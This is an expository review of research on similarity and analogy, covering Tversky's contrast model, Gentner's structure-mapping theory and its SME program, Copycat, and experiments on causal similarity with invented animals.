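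In the contrast model, we make the same choice when we list the features and set their saliences and the values of θ, α and β. For example, a student of anatomy might ignore whether a heart beats. Setting the salience of "beating" to zero raises the similarity of the real heart to the plastic model from 3.4 to 5.8.

So Gärdenfors's answer works, but once we know what someone judged, we can nearly always find weights that give that judgment in either model. The models make risky predictions only if something other than the judgment fixes the weights.

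### The diagnosticity effect

Tversky argued that a feature gets more weight when it helps to divide the things under consideration into groups. Being real is useless for sorting lions, horses and eagles, since all are real, but it becomes useful once the set includes centaurs and mermaids. Tversky called this usefulness the feature's diagnostic value. Things should therefore seem more alike when they fall into the same group, and adding or replacing one item can change the groups.

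The experiment in which people compared Austria with Sweden and Hungary was one test of this rule. In another, Tversky showed people a drawing of a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most similar to it. One was frowning, one was smiling, and the third was either a second smiling face or a second frowning one. With a second smiling face in the set, people tended to sort the faces into smiling and not smiling, which put the neutral face with the frowning one. With a second frowning face, they tended to put it with the smiling one. The judgments of similarity moved in the same direction:

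| Third face | Chose the original frowning face | Chose the original smiling face |
|---|---|---|
| smiling | 44% | 42% |
| frowning | 12% | 80% |

Vote splitting is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Suppose half of people think a neutral face looks most like a frown, and the other half think it looks most like a smile. If two of the three faces to choose from are smiling, the second half split their votes, and the original smiling face gets only about 25%. If two are frowning, the first half split theirs. The percentages change a lot even though nobody has changed their mind about how similar any two faces are. Psychologists call this a substitution effect. Asking people to rank all three faces removes it, because the researcher can then check whether the original frowning face ranks above the original smiling one, regardless of where the third face ranks.

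Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, did this in four studies, two with faces and two with countries. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. About 200 to 250 people took part in each similarity task, either Dutch students or American online workers. When they counted first choices, as Tversky had, they found an average effect of 4.75%, much smaller than the original. When they used the rankings, they detected no overall effect. The standardized effect size fell from 0.23 to 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25.

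In one of the four studies, in which Americans saw faces, a shift of 17.5 percentage points remained after the correction, compared with −2.9, −1.2 and 1.2 points in the other three. Evers and Lakens suggest that this result is either a false positive or a sign that the effect exists only for features people can see in front of them. An earlier experiment by Medin and Kroll gives the second possibility a little support. They used geometrical shapes and removed substitution, and people favoured the option the diagnosticity rule predicts in 55% of trials, where chance would give 50%.

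In Tversky's own data, too, the reversal between Sweden and Hungary is poor evidence that Norway made Austria seem less like Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland among the countries people could choose as most similar to Austria, Sweden's share fell by 35 points, but 26% of people chose Norway. If all of them would have put Sweden second, and everyone who chose Poland would have put Hungary second, then Sweden beat Hungary for 49% of people when Poland was an option and 40% when Norway was, a shift of only 9 points. The same correction to the faces still leaves a shift of 24 points.

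The best-known rule for predicting how the weights change with the set of options therefore has little support for things like countries, whose features come from memory. This does not refute the contrast model, which works with any weights.

### What the two models leave out

Tversky allowed features of any kind, including what a thing is for and how it is related to other things. But his contrast model treats them all as a list of separate attributes. Suppose one card shows a red circle above a blue square, and another shows a blue circle above a red square. Both have the features red, blue, circle and square, so they are identical under the model. We could add combinations such as "red circle" to the list, but ten colours and ten shapes make a hundred of them, even before we consider which shape is on top. A space with one axis for the amount of red and another for the number of circles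 has the same problem.

How parts are connected also matters in hearts. Some babies are born with the two great arteries attached to the wrong ventricles. Their hearts have the same parts as a healthy heart, but blood returning from the body goes back to the body without passing through the lungs.

Judgments of category and similarity can also differ, although many theories of categorization assume that people put a thing in the category it is most similar to. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people to think of a round object about 3 inches across, halfway between a US quarter (1 inch) and the smallest pizza they could imagine (about 5 inches). His other pairs also combined a kind of thing that has a fixed size with one whose size varies. When asked which kind the object belonged to, 63% chose the variable kind, such as the pizza. When asked which kind it was more similar to, 69%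 chose the fixed kind, such as the quarter. The answers should have agreed if both came from the same measure of similarity.

Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results, which are reviewed in Thibaut and Dupont's *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (1997). In a close replication, Smith and Sloman (1994) found that 67% of people put the object in the variable category, but similarity judgments were split evenly instead of favouring the quarter. When they added that the object was silver-coloured, the gap between categorization and similarity disappeared, with 77% calling it a quarter and 74% judging it more similar to one. Stewart and Chater report in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* that Smith and Sloman found a gap only when people had to explain their decisions aloud.

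Thibaut and Dupont separated categorization from similarity much more clearly, using invented shapes with four legs and a striking top. The legs determined the category. They were grouped as one and three in one category and as two and two in the other. The top was only a clue, since a mushroom shape was common in one category and an angular shape in the other. After learning the categories, 22 students saw new shapes with the legs of one category and the typical top of the other. In one condition, 10 of 11 students consistently sorted these shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the same top. Only 2 of 11 students did this in the other condition, where each top had also appeared once in the wrong category during training.

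Rips concluded that categorization and similarity are different processes. Thibaut and Dupont think both are the same process applied to different features. Their results fit either view, but their view requires the feature weights to change between two questions about the same object.

Stewart and Chater tested how a category's variability affects classification. Students learned two categories of circles with a dot on the edge. The dots were close together in one category and more spread out in the other. Students then classified a circle whose dot was exactly halfway between the nearest examples of the two categories. When they had seen the examples one at a time, they tended to put it in the less variable category, as most models based on distance from remembered examples predict. When the researchers made the difference in spread easier to notice, students tended to put it in the more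 variable category. In further experiments that changed how variable the categories were, neither similarity to remembered examples nor the statistical spread of each category could explain all the results.

A distance model can still account for Rips's original result if similarity falls faster for some categories than for others. Suppose it halves with every half inch from a quarter, but only with every 2 inches from the smallest pizza. The object, 2 inches from each, then has one sixteenth of the maximum similarity to a quarter and half the maximum similarity to the pizza, so people call it a pizza. When they judge similarity directly, they might use the same rate for both. But this only describes what people do, without explaining why it makes sense to be stricter about quarters. It makes sense because a mint makes all quarters the same size, while a cook can make a pizza almost any size.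 That information isn't contained in the object's diameter or its distance from other objects.

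## Structural similarity: shared relations

Three is to six as two is to four, and also as 200 is to 400. Both analogies are equally good because they depend only on the second number in each pair being twice the first, even though three is more like two than like 200 in most respects. Gentner uses this example to argue against the idea that people judge analogies by counting shared and unshared features. Likewise, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the analogy is just as good if they have different shapes.

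Very different things can be structurally similar, as in an example from *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Gentner and Forbus, 2025). In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a key part of the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that dropping a protection because it was working was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. A law and an umbrella share almost no attributes, but both prevent a harm that would return without them, and in both cases the mistake is to treat the absence of the harm as a reason to remove the protection.

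### The rules of structure mapping

Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes how people find a shared pattern like this. Suppose the base contains the objects b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, and a mapping pairs them with t₁, t₂, t₃ in the target. The theory has three rules for what carries over:

- Attributes drop out. If b₁ is yellow, that is no reason to expect t₁ to be yellow.
- Relations carry over where possible, so R(b₁, b₂) suggests R(t₁, t₂).
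- Relations that belong to a connected system have priority over isolated ones.

The pairing must also be consistent, and a very short analogy shows what this involves: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky."

CHASE (Fido, Fluffy)

CHASE (Fluffy, Squeaky)

The two sentences share the relation CHASE. Under a constraint called parallel connectivity, if two relations correspond, the things that fill the same roles in them must correspond too. Fido in the first sentence therefore corresponds to Fluffy in the second, because both are chasing, and Fluffy in the first corresponds to Squeaky in the second, because both are being chased. A second constraint, one-to-one correspondence, allows each thing only one match. Fluffy in the first sentence therefore can't also correspond to Fluffy in the second, although they are the same animal and share every attribute. If we then learn that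 Fluffy hid because Fido was chasing her, we might infer from the mapping that Squeaky hid as well.

Here the relation is the same word in both sentences. Gentner's original theory required relations to be identical to match. If they only had to be similar, the theory would need an account of that similarity, which would need another account, and so on without end. Gentner assumed instead that similar relations have some identical component. Gentner and Forbus give the example of Fido racing around after Fluffy and Mary repeatedly texting Fred. People can redescribe both as pursuing, and then the relations match. This keeps the requirement of identity, but redescription needs a limit, because almost any two relations match if we describe them vaguely enough. Gentner and Forbus allow only a slightly more abstract relation that captures a common core of meaning.

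The priority for connected systems is called systematicity. Gentner explains it with Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter. Both facts are relations between the same two objects, but people carry over only the first, and conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron. The reason is that mass is tied to the other relations in the comparison:

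F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

Here F is the attraction between the sun and the planet, G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, R is the distance between them, and a₁ and a₂ are their accelerations. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. If the attraction were weaker, the distance would grow. Temperature does not appear in the equation, so cooling the sun would not change the orbit. For the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the formula for the attraction, and the rest of the system is the same. People don't need to know the equations to use systematicity, as long as they have some idea that force, mass and motion are connected.

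The principle selects a system of relations for how well connected it is, whether or not it is true. For example, physicists later abandoned the idea that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, although it belonged to the best-connected part of the analogy.

The systematicity principle also doesn't refer to causes, but it usually selects causal knowledge because it favours relations between relations, which is the form such knowledge usually takes. Gentner gives the example of someone who hears that heat is like water. This person knows that a vessel can have a lid and that water flows out of a punctured vessel, and the second fact is more useful for understanding how a warm house loses heat in winter. A rule that favours causes could also select the second fact, but Gentner thought such a rule would be too narrow, since some analogies are spatial or mathematical.

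### Water flow and heat flow in the structure-mapping engine

The structure-mapping engine, or SME, is a computer program from 1986 that carries out these rules. Gentner and Forbus, a computer scientist, illustrate it with two simple set-ups. In the base, a pipe connects a large beaker of water to a small vial, and water flows from the beaker to the vial. In the target, a metal bar connects warm coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar. The program receives these statements:

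| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER [PRESSURE (beaker), PRESSURE (vial)] | GREATER [TEMPERATURE (coffee), TEMPERATURE (ice cube)] |
| FLOW (beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW (coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE [the greater pressure, the flow] | |
| GREATER [DIAMETER (beaker), DIAMETER (vial)] | |
| LIQUID (water) | LIQUID (coffee) |

The target has no CAUSE statement because the learner doesn't yet know why heat flows.

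In the first stage, the program makes every local match it can. It pairs FLOW with FLOW and LIQUID with LIQUID. It also pairs the temperature comparison with both the pressure comparison and the diameter comparison, since all three use GREATER. Each match then leads to matches between the things the paired terms apply to. PRESSURE can be paired with TEMPERATURE, a different quantity, because they fill the same place in matching relations. The program ignores contradictions at this stage, so the coffee is paired with the beaker in some matches and with the water in another.

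In the second stage, the program groups the matches into clusters that satisfy both consistency constraints, and scores each cluster. Larger clusters score higher, and so do deeper ones, in which relations govern other relations. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, explain that each match adds some of its score to the matches below it. As a simplified example, suppose every match starts with 1 point and adds its whole score to the match directly beneath it. Three matches in a chain then score 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6, while three unconnected matches total 3.

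In the third stage, the program starts with the highest-scoring cluster and adds any others that are consistent with it. It then looks for statements in the base that are connected to the matched system but have no partner in the target, and carries them over as candidate inferences.

The pressure match beats the diameter match at the second stage. Taken alone, the two are equally good, because the beaker exceeds the vial in both pressure and diameter, just as the coffee exceeds the ice cube in temperature. But in the base, CAUSE connects the pressure difference to the flow, so the pressure and flow matches belong together, while the diameter difference isn't connected to anything. The diameter match can't be added to the winning cluster, because the temperature comparison is already matched with the pressure comparison. The liquid match also fails, because it would pair water with coffee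 when water is already paired with heat. The CAUSE statement remains unmatched, and carrying it over gives the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

This agrees with the physics. If the water in a wide beaker and a narrow vial stands at the same height, the pressure is the same at both ends of the pipe and no water flows, however much wider the beaker is.

SME starts from identical relations partly to save work. There are 24 ways to pair four objects with four others, and more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten with ten, so no program can try every mapping between two detailed situations. Some other models reduce the work by choosing a structure in one case and projecting it onto the other. The two methods often reach the same mapping, but SME treats the base and the target equally until it draws inferences, while a projection model gives one of them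 priority from the start.

### Evidence that people align structure

Markman and Gentner tested whether comparing two things makes people attend to shared relations. They drew eight pairs of pictures in which similar-looking objects had different roles. In one picture a man gives food to a woman, and in the other a woman gives food to a squirrel. The experimenter pointed to the woman in the first picture and asked which thing in the second picture went with her. People who matched by appearance would choose the other woman, while people who matched by role would choose the squirrel, which is also receiving food.

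Some students answered straight away, while others did something else with the pictures first. There were 12 students in each group in the first experiment and 24 in the second.

| What students did first | Matched by role, first experiment | Matched by role, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 42% | 47% |
| rated how similar the two pictures were | 69% | 69% |
| studied the pictures one at a time | 44% | |
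| rated how artistic the pictures were | | 39% |

Rating similarity made students more likely to choose the squirrel, but merely looking at the pictures or judging them on something else did not. If similarity is mainly a matter of shared attributes, rating it should have drawn attention to the two women instead. The effect appeared in six of the eight pairs in the first experiment and in all eight in the second. After rating similarity, students still matched by looks about 30% of the time.

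When Markman and Gentner gave SME descriptions of these two pictures, the mapping by role scored 12.94 and the best mapping by looks scored 11.28. This is weaker evidence than the students' choices because the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and assumed that people encode more higher-order relations for the giving of food than for the rest of the scene, which favours the mapping by role. The simulation does explain why matching by looks remains attractive, since adding shared attributes to the two women would raise that mapping's score.

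Gentner and Markman (1997) concluded that "similarity is like analogy". In their view, people use the same alignment process to compare two similar dogs as they do to compare an atom to the solar system.

The picture experiments show that people use relations, but not that they prefer connected systems of relations to isolated ones. Clement and Gentner (1989) tested for this preference in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, using stories about imaginary planets. One story describes the Tams, creatures that grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has used up the minerals in one spot and must move. A grown Tam also can't feed on a new rock, because its underbelly has adapted to the old one.

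The target story is about robots that gather data with probes. Like the Tams, the robots sometimes stop using their probes, and they can't work on a new planet. Both facts therefore match the base, but only one of them has a matching cause, and the researchers varied which one:

| Fact about the robots | Cause in version 1 | Cause in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They sometimes stop using their probes | They have run out of data in one place (same as the Tams) | Their computers overheat |
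| Their probes can't work on a new planet | The delicate probes would not survive the flight | The probes have adapted to one planet (same as the Tams) |

Twenty-four students read both stories in four such analogies and rated from 1 to 7 how well each fact supported the analogy. Facts with a shared cause averaged 6.28 and the others 4.88. Another 24 students, who read only the target stories, rated the two facts nearly equal in importance (5.22 and 5.31). When the first group had to choose one fact, they chose the one with the shared cause 76 times out of 96, and in 56 of those cases they explained their choice by the similar cause. Some students who chose the other fact wrote as if it had a matching cause too, although the story gave a different one.

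A second experiment tested inference. Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target story but left in information that could lead to them, and asked students to predict something new about the robots. Of the predictions by 16 students who had read both stories, 53% were the fact with the shared cause and 12% were the fact without one. Another 16 students, who had read only the target, predicted each fact 12% of the time. The results were less clear when students chose between two ready-made predictions. The group that had read both stories chose the one with the shared cause significantly more often than the other group in only two of the four analogies.

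These experiments are good evidence that people judge a match by what it is connected to. But all the connecting relations in the stories were causal, so the experiments don't establish that other kinds of connection have the same effect. A theory that gave special weight to causes would predict the same results.

### Half a second of a metaphor

SME treats the base and the target alike until it has aligned them, which seems wrong for metaphors. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" makes sense but "Some bulldozers are salesmen" does not, which suggests that people start with what they know about bulldozers and apply it to salesmen.

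Wolff and Gentner (2011) tested this by limiting how long people had to think. A sentence appeared on a screen for a set time, and students then had 400 milliseconds to press a key to show whether it was comprehensible. In the third experiment, 32 students saw the sentences for either 500 or 1,600 milliseconds. These are the percentages they judged comprehensible:

| Sentence | 500 ms | 1,600 ms |
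|---|---|---|
| Literal ("Some birds are robins") | 75% | 94% |
| Metaphor ("Some salesmen are bulldozers") | 36% | 55% |
| Reversed metaphor ("Some bulldozers are salesmen") | 37% | 29% |
| Scrambled metaphor ("Some rumors are jails") | 21% | 11% |

At 500 milliseconds, direction made no difference. Students weren't guessing, since they accepted most of the literal sentences and more of the metaphors than of the scrambled ones. At 1,600 milliseconds they clearly preferred the normal direction. An earlier experiment also found little difference at 600 milliseconds, when acceptance was 39% for metaphors and 36% for reversed ones. At 1,200 milliseconds the rates were 52% and 37%, so the preference seems to emerge between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds.

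The early result could have arisen because people already associate the paired words, as they do milk and cow. Wolff and Gentner checked this with a statistical measure of word association in a large collection of texts. Pairs from the metaphors scored 0.058, which was not reliably different from the 0.037 for pairs from the scrambled metaphors. The literal pairs scored 0.461.

The results still call for caution, partly because many answers to the metaphors came too late to count when the display was short (45% for the normal direction and 41% for the reversed one). During practice, the researchers also told students they were wrong if they called a reversed metaphor comprehensible. This feedback could have increased the later difference, but it wouldn't explain why there was no difference at 500 milliseconds.

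A larger problem for structure mapping is that the early stage may not involve relations. Separate raters had judged how much relational structure the two words in each metaphor shared. They rated "Some lawyers are sponges" high and "Some teachers are sponges" low. At 500 milliseconds, students found the high group no more comprehensible than the low group (33% and 40%). The high group had the expected advantage only at 1,600 milliseconds (53% and 31%). The experiment therefore supports the claim that people begin by treating both words alike, but people would also do this if they were quickly comparing attributes.

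### Where surface similarity ends

Most researchers agree that the colour of the sun is a surface feature in the comparison with an atom, and that its attraction to the planets is a structural one. They disagree about how to distinguish the two. Gentner classifies a feature by whether the statement describing it expresses an attribute or a relation. The psychologist Keith Holyoak classifies it by its relevance to a purpose, and in 1985 defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, applied this idea to problem solving. They count a feature as structural if it plays a causal role in determining which solutions are possible, and as a surface feature otherwise.

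The two criteria often agree, but it is easy to find cases where they don't:

| Likeness | Goal | By form | By relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stars are yellow | explain why planets orbit | surface | surface |
| Each star is hotter than its planet | explain why planets orbit | structural | surface |
| Each star is hotter than its planet | find planets with liquid water | structural | structural |
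| Both hearts weigh 300 grams | choose a heart that fits a patient's chest | surface | structural |

A feature's form doesn't determine whether it is relevant. "Hotter than" is always a relation, because it relates two things, but its relevance depends on the goal. A star's heat has no effect on an orbit but a large effect on whether water freezes. A surgeon can't ignore the weight of a heart, even though it is an attribute of a single thing.

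In practice, Gentner's position is less strict than a purely formal test. Systematicity already excludes "hotter than" from the comparison with the atom, so both sides expect people to ignore that relation. The surface matches in the Karla the hawk experiment also included simple relations.

The example of the heart's weight shows how much depends on wording. A defender of the formal test can say that the surgeon really cares about a relation, namely whether the heart is larger than the space in the chest. But the same move works in reverse. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, point out that a relation turns into an attribute when one of its terms never changes. To pick up a glass, a person needs to know the distance between the glass and their hand, which looks like a relation:

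DISTANCE (glass, hand)

If the person only ever reaches with that hand, the brain could store the same information as a property of the glass:

HAND-DISTANCE (glass)

Hummel and Heaton think part of the visual system may work like this. The shortcut fails for a relation such as "can fit inside", where both terms vary. The result of the formal test therefore depends on how someone represents the facts.

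The test of relevance requires knowing which features of a problem determine its solution. People need to understand the problem fairly well to know this, and they often use an analogy because they don't. Gentner argued that we can't learn anything new from an analogy if we select matches by whether they are appropriate. For example, a learner who already knew that temperature difference was the relevant feature of the coffee and the ice cube would hardly need the comparison with water.

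People clearly use the same base differently for different purposes. A later model by Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard combined both approaches. According to Davies's (2002) summary of their 1989 paper, the model lets structure, meaning and purpose all influence the mapping. Gentner accepts that goals affect what people have in mind before they map and which inferences they keep afterwards, but not that they affect the mapping itself. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because, on either view, a change of goal can change the final answer.

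In the study using stories about the Tams, Clement and Gentner deliberately gave students no problem to solve, but students still preferred facts with a shared cause. This is some evidence that people can select relations without a practical goal. For the ratings, students had to imagine defending the analogy in a debate, which is a kind of goal, but the instructions for making a prediction did not mention a debate.

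### Who describes the two cases?

If we delete the CAUSE statement from the description of the water, the pressure match and the diameter match each consist of one comparison between two quantities. They then score equally, and SME has nothing to carry over to the heat. SME can find the right analogy only because someone wrote down that pressure causes flow and left out most other facts about the beaker.

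Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, turned this into a general objection. They argued that deciding how to describe a situation is a large part of finding an analogy, and that a program given finished descriptions skips that part. They didn't think another program could supply the descriptions either. In their view, perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, because what someone notices in a situation depends on what they are comparing it with.

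Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed in the 1980s, builds its descriptions of a problem while solving it. It solves puzzles with strings of letters, such as "abc changes to abd; what does ijk change to?" The obvious answer is ijl. If we replace ijk with iijjkk, the answer depends on how we describe the string. If we describe it as six letters and change the last one, we get iijjkl. If we describe it as three pairs and change the last pair, we get iijjll, which most people would probably prefer. The string alone doesn't determine which description to use, but comparing it with abc favors the pairs, because they match the three letters of abc one to one.

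Copycat builds its description of a problem as it runs instead of starting from a fixed one. Many small procedures, called codelets, run in parallel. Some propose groups of letters, others propose links between the strings, and others break up earlier proposals. Concepts in a network, such as "successor" and "group", become more or less active as the codelets run, and this affects which codelets run next. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) presents dynamic representation-building as an addition to the usual stages of analogy, which start with recognizing a base and end with learning from the result. In this proposal, a model builds representations while the other processes run.

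In *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied to critics of structure mapping. They defended a general mapping process that works on any subject matter and is separate from the processes that build representations. SME can compare heat with water or one story with another, while Copycat works only on letter strings. Copycat also relies on its designers' choices, such as the decision to include "successor" among its available concepts. Burns's (1995) review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, published under the same title, raised the possible criticism that the designer codes the codelets in advance.

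The objection that researchers tailor the descriptions to get the analogy they want has become much weaker since then. Gentner and Forbus report that people wrote most of SME's early inputs by hand, but that for the past two decades most have come from separate systems for language, vision or reasoning. One of these, CogSketch, computes from drawings which shapes are above, inside or touching others. Together with SME, it scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Nobody tailored the description of each puzzle to produce the right answer, although the designers chose the kinds of relation that CogSketch can detect.

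This doesn't answer the claim that description and comparison are inseparable, and some of Gentner's own research supports a weaker form of it. In the experiment with the ambiguous drawing, which Gentner helped to write up, students saw three prongs or four depending on the figure beside it. Gentner and Forbus also cite evidence that children who compare two things can notice a relation they missed when looking at each one separately. They count this in favour of SME, because alignment can bring out a common pattern that nobody selected beforehand. But SME can only align relations that are already somewhere in its input, and a relation that a child has not yet noticed may not be there to align.

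## Causal similarity: shared causes and effects

A toilet cistern and a room with a thermostat have the same pattern of causes and effects. As the water in the cistern rises, it lifts a float that closes the inlet valve. As the room warms up, the thermostat switches off the heater. In both cases, something builds up until it shuts off its own supply. But the mechanisms differ, since the cistern uses a float and the room uses a temperature sensor and an electrical switch.

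A cattle trough with a float valve shares both its causal pattern and its mechanism with the cistern. Other pairs can share only the pattern, so causal similarity comes in two grades.

The grade affects which inferences are safe. A slow leak in the cistern makes its valve keep reopening, and we can correctly infer from the shared pattern that the heater will keep coming back on if someone leaves a window open. Limescale can also jam the cistern's valve, which is a good reason to check the trough's valve but no reason to check the heater's thermostat.

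The philosopher Mary Hesse made causal relations central to analogical arguments. The experiments with stories about the Tams did not separate causes from other connections, or compare the effect of a shared cause with that of greater overall similarity. Psychologists have since done both, mostly using invented animals so that people can't rely on what they already know.

### A cause stated for only one animal

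The psychologist Mary Lassaline gave people short arguments about pairs of animals. In one, animals A and B both have a weak immune system. A also has flaky, unpigmented skin, while B has a keen sense of smell, and the conclusion is that A has a keen sense of smell too. Wu and Gentner's *Structure in Category-Based Induction* (1998) reports that people rated the argument as stronger when Lassaline added that B's weak immune system causes its keen sense of smell.

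The added statement is only about animal B, so it doesn't give the two animals anything new in common. In her dissertation, *Constraints on similarity as a constraint on induction*, Lassaline found that a relation made two animals seem more similar only if both had it. A relation strengthened an inference only if it connected an attribute the animals shared to the one being inferred. The statement about animal B does this, because both animals have a weak immune system. Extra shared attributes raised both similarity ratings and the strength of the inference.

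Lassaline extended these results to a relation that isn't explicitly causal, where one feature develops before another. This supports Gentner's view that many kinds of connection matter, although people may take the order of development as a hint about causes. Causes still seem to matter more, because Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, cite a 1996 paper in which Lassaline found that a causal relation supported inferences better than a non-causal relation of the same form.

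Wu and Gentner then made people choose between a shared cause and shared attributes. In one of their items, students read about three animals:

| Animal A | Animal B | Animal C |
|---|---|---|
| muscular forearms | overactive thyroid | muscular forearms |
| sensitive gums | underdeveloped visual system | sensitive gums |
| high risk of strokes | (the thyroid causes the visual problem) | overactive thyroid |

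Students had to infer whether animal C also had a high risk of strokes or an underdeveloped visual system. Animal C shares two attributes with A and only one with B, so counting shared attributes favours strokes. But 14 of the 16 students chose the property with the shared cause on at least 11 of 12 such items. One student usually made the opposite choice, and one had no clear preference. For half the students, the researchers swapped the two answers, so that strokes became the effect of the thyroid problem. The preference therefore can't be due to one property being more believable.

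In an earlier experiment, animal C shared one attribute with each of the other animals, and 13 of 16 students chose the causal answer on at least 13 of 16 items. These effects are large, but the alternative answers were weak, because students had no reason to think that muscular forearms or sensitive gums were related to strokes.

### When people know what causes a property

In 2006, the psychologist Bob Rehder published five experiments on how much overall similarity matters once people know why something has a property. Students learned about invented categories, such as Kehoe Ants. They read that each typical feature of these ants, such as blood high in iron sulfate or a hyperactive immune system, occurs in 75% of them. They then saw an ant with a new property. Some properties came with an explanation, such as venom that stings because of the iron sulfate, while others, such as having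 parasites attached to the eyes, did not.

In the first experiment, 30 students estimated how many Kehoe Ants had the new property. When the property was not explained, they gave higher estimates if the ant they had seen was more typical of its kind. An explanation reduced this effect on average, but the students fell into two groups of 15. One group gave higher estimates for explained properties and ignored typicality, while the other relied on typicality and ignored the explanations.

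In the second experiment, 24 students saw the same property in two ants. Without an explanation, they estimated that 63.7% of Kehoe Ants had it if the two ants were very different, and 54.6% if they were alike in every listed feature. This makes sense, because a property found in very different ants is less likely to depend on something peculiar to a few of them. With an explanation, the average estimate rose to 75.0% and no longer depended on how different the ants were.

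The third experiment tested similarity directly by asking another 24 students how likely a second ant was to have the same property as the first. Without an explanation, their ratings were 34 points higher on a 100-point scale when the ants matched on three of four features than when they matched on one. With an explanation, the difference was only 6 points, and students mainly considered whether the second ant had the cause. All but one student followed this pattern.

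Rehder's last two experiments tested which causes lead people to generalize most widely. Making iron sulfate the cause of the ant's other three features, and so more central to what the ant is like, had no effect. What mattered was how common the cause was and how reliably it worked. Rehder wrote this as:

P(N) = m × P(C)

Here P(N) is the proportion of ants with the new property, P(C) is the proportion with its cause, and m is the chance that the cause, when present, produces the property. If 75% of ants have blood high in iron sulfate, and this makes the venom sting in 80% of those ants, then 60% of all ants have venom that stings.

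Students' estimates followed this rule quite closely. In a preliminary experiment, they averaged 89.9% when nine in ten members of a kind had the cause and 54.0% when six in ten did. In another, they averaged 86.0% for a cause that always worked and 68.1% for one that often did. In the fifth experiment, every member had one feature that caused a second, which caused a third, which caused a fourth. Estimates were highest for new properties caused by the first feature and fell for those caused by features later in the chain.

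These experiments show that a known cause can nearly eliminate the influence of overall similarity. However, the explanation was on the screen when students made their estimates. Outside a laboratory, they would have had to remember it, and similarity might then have mattered more.

### A cause that prevents the effect

The students in these experiments made stronger inferences when two animals shared more of the features that mattered, but in 2008 the psychologists Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak found that an inference can also become stronger when the animals share fewer features. They described an animal that had a certain effect, along with two features that tend to produce the effect and one that tends to prevent it. People then judged whether a second animal would have the effect too.

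In *Inference processes in causal analogies*, Colhoun and Gentner (2009) repeated the experiment with 70 students. About half rated how similar the two animals were, and the others estimated how likely the effect was in the second animal.

| Features of the second animal | Similarity to the first (out of 10) | Likelihood of the effect (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| both producing causes and the preventive cause | 7.5 | 74 |
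| both producing causes | 6.4 | 89 |
| one producing cause and the preventive cause | 5.0 | 46 |

Removing the preventive cause made the second animal less like the first but more likely to have the effect. Lee and Holyoak found that people also reasoned from causes when the base was a story about three liquids and the target a story about three stars. People can therefore reason from causes when two cases share a causal pattern but hardly any mechanism.

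A version by Holyoak and colleagues shows how the probabilities work. It uses two imaginary animals called trovids, and the first has three mutations. In this diagram, a plus sign marks a mutation that makes flaky skin more likely, and a minus sign marks one that works against it:

A (+) → flaky skin

B (+) → flaky skin

C (−) → flaky skin

Suppose mutations A and B each independently produce flaky skin in 80% of the trovids that have them. If a trovid has both, the chance that neither produces flaky skin is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the chance of flaky skin is 96%. This way of combining causes is called a noisy-OR. Now suppose mutation C prevents flaky skin in a quarter of the trovids that would otherwise have it. The chance of flaky skin is then 0.96 × 0.75 = 72% for a trovid with all three mutations, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% for one with only B and C.

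The students didn't know how strong the mutations were, but they could learn something from the first trovid. Holyoak and colleagues assumed that people start out treating every strength from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On that assumption, a mutation acting alone has a 1/2 chance of producing flaky skin. After it has done so once, the chance rises to 2/3, because the mutation is now more likely to be strong. In the same way, if the first trovid has all three mutations and flaky skin, mutations A and B are probably fairly strong and mutation C fairly weak. If its skin is normal, the opposite is more likely.

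Twenty students read that the first trovid had flaky skin, and another 20 read that it did not. They estimated how many of 100 animals just like the second trovid would have flaky skin. The calculated percentages come from a simplified version of the model that omits the unnamed background cause Holyoak and colleagues included.

| Mutations in the second trovid | Students, if the first had flaky skin | Calculated | Students, if the first did not | Calculated |
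|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 74 | 54 | 19 | 27 |
| A and B | 95 | 81 | 92 | 71 |
| B and C | 29 | 37 | 18 | 18 |

The calculation predicts the correct order but not the size of every difference. For example, when mutation C was absent, students were much more confident than these assumptions justify. Still, they clearly used what had happened to the first trovid. For a trovid with all three mutations, their average estimate was 74 or 19, depending only on whether the first trovid had flaky skin.

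The preventive cause has the opposite effect when people reason backwards from an effect to its cause. Another 20 students read that the second trovid had flaky skin, but not whether it had mutation A. They estimated how often mutation A would have been present and produced the flaky skin. The average estimate was 80 when only mutation C was present, 74 when mutations B and C were both present, and 45 when only B was. Mutation B is enough to explain flaky skin when nothing counteracts it, but if mutation C was counteracting it, mutation A is more likely to have contributed.

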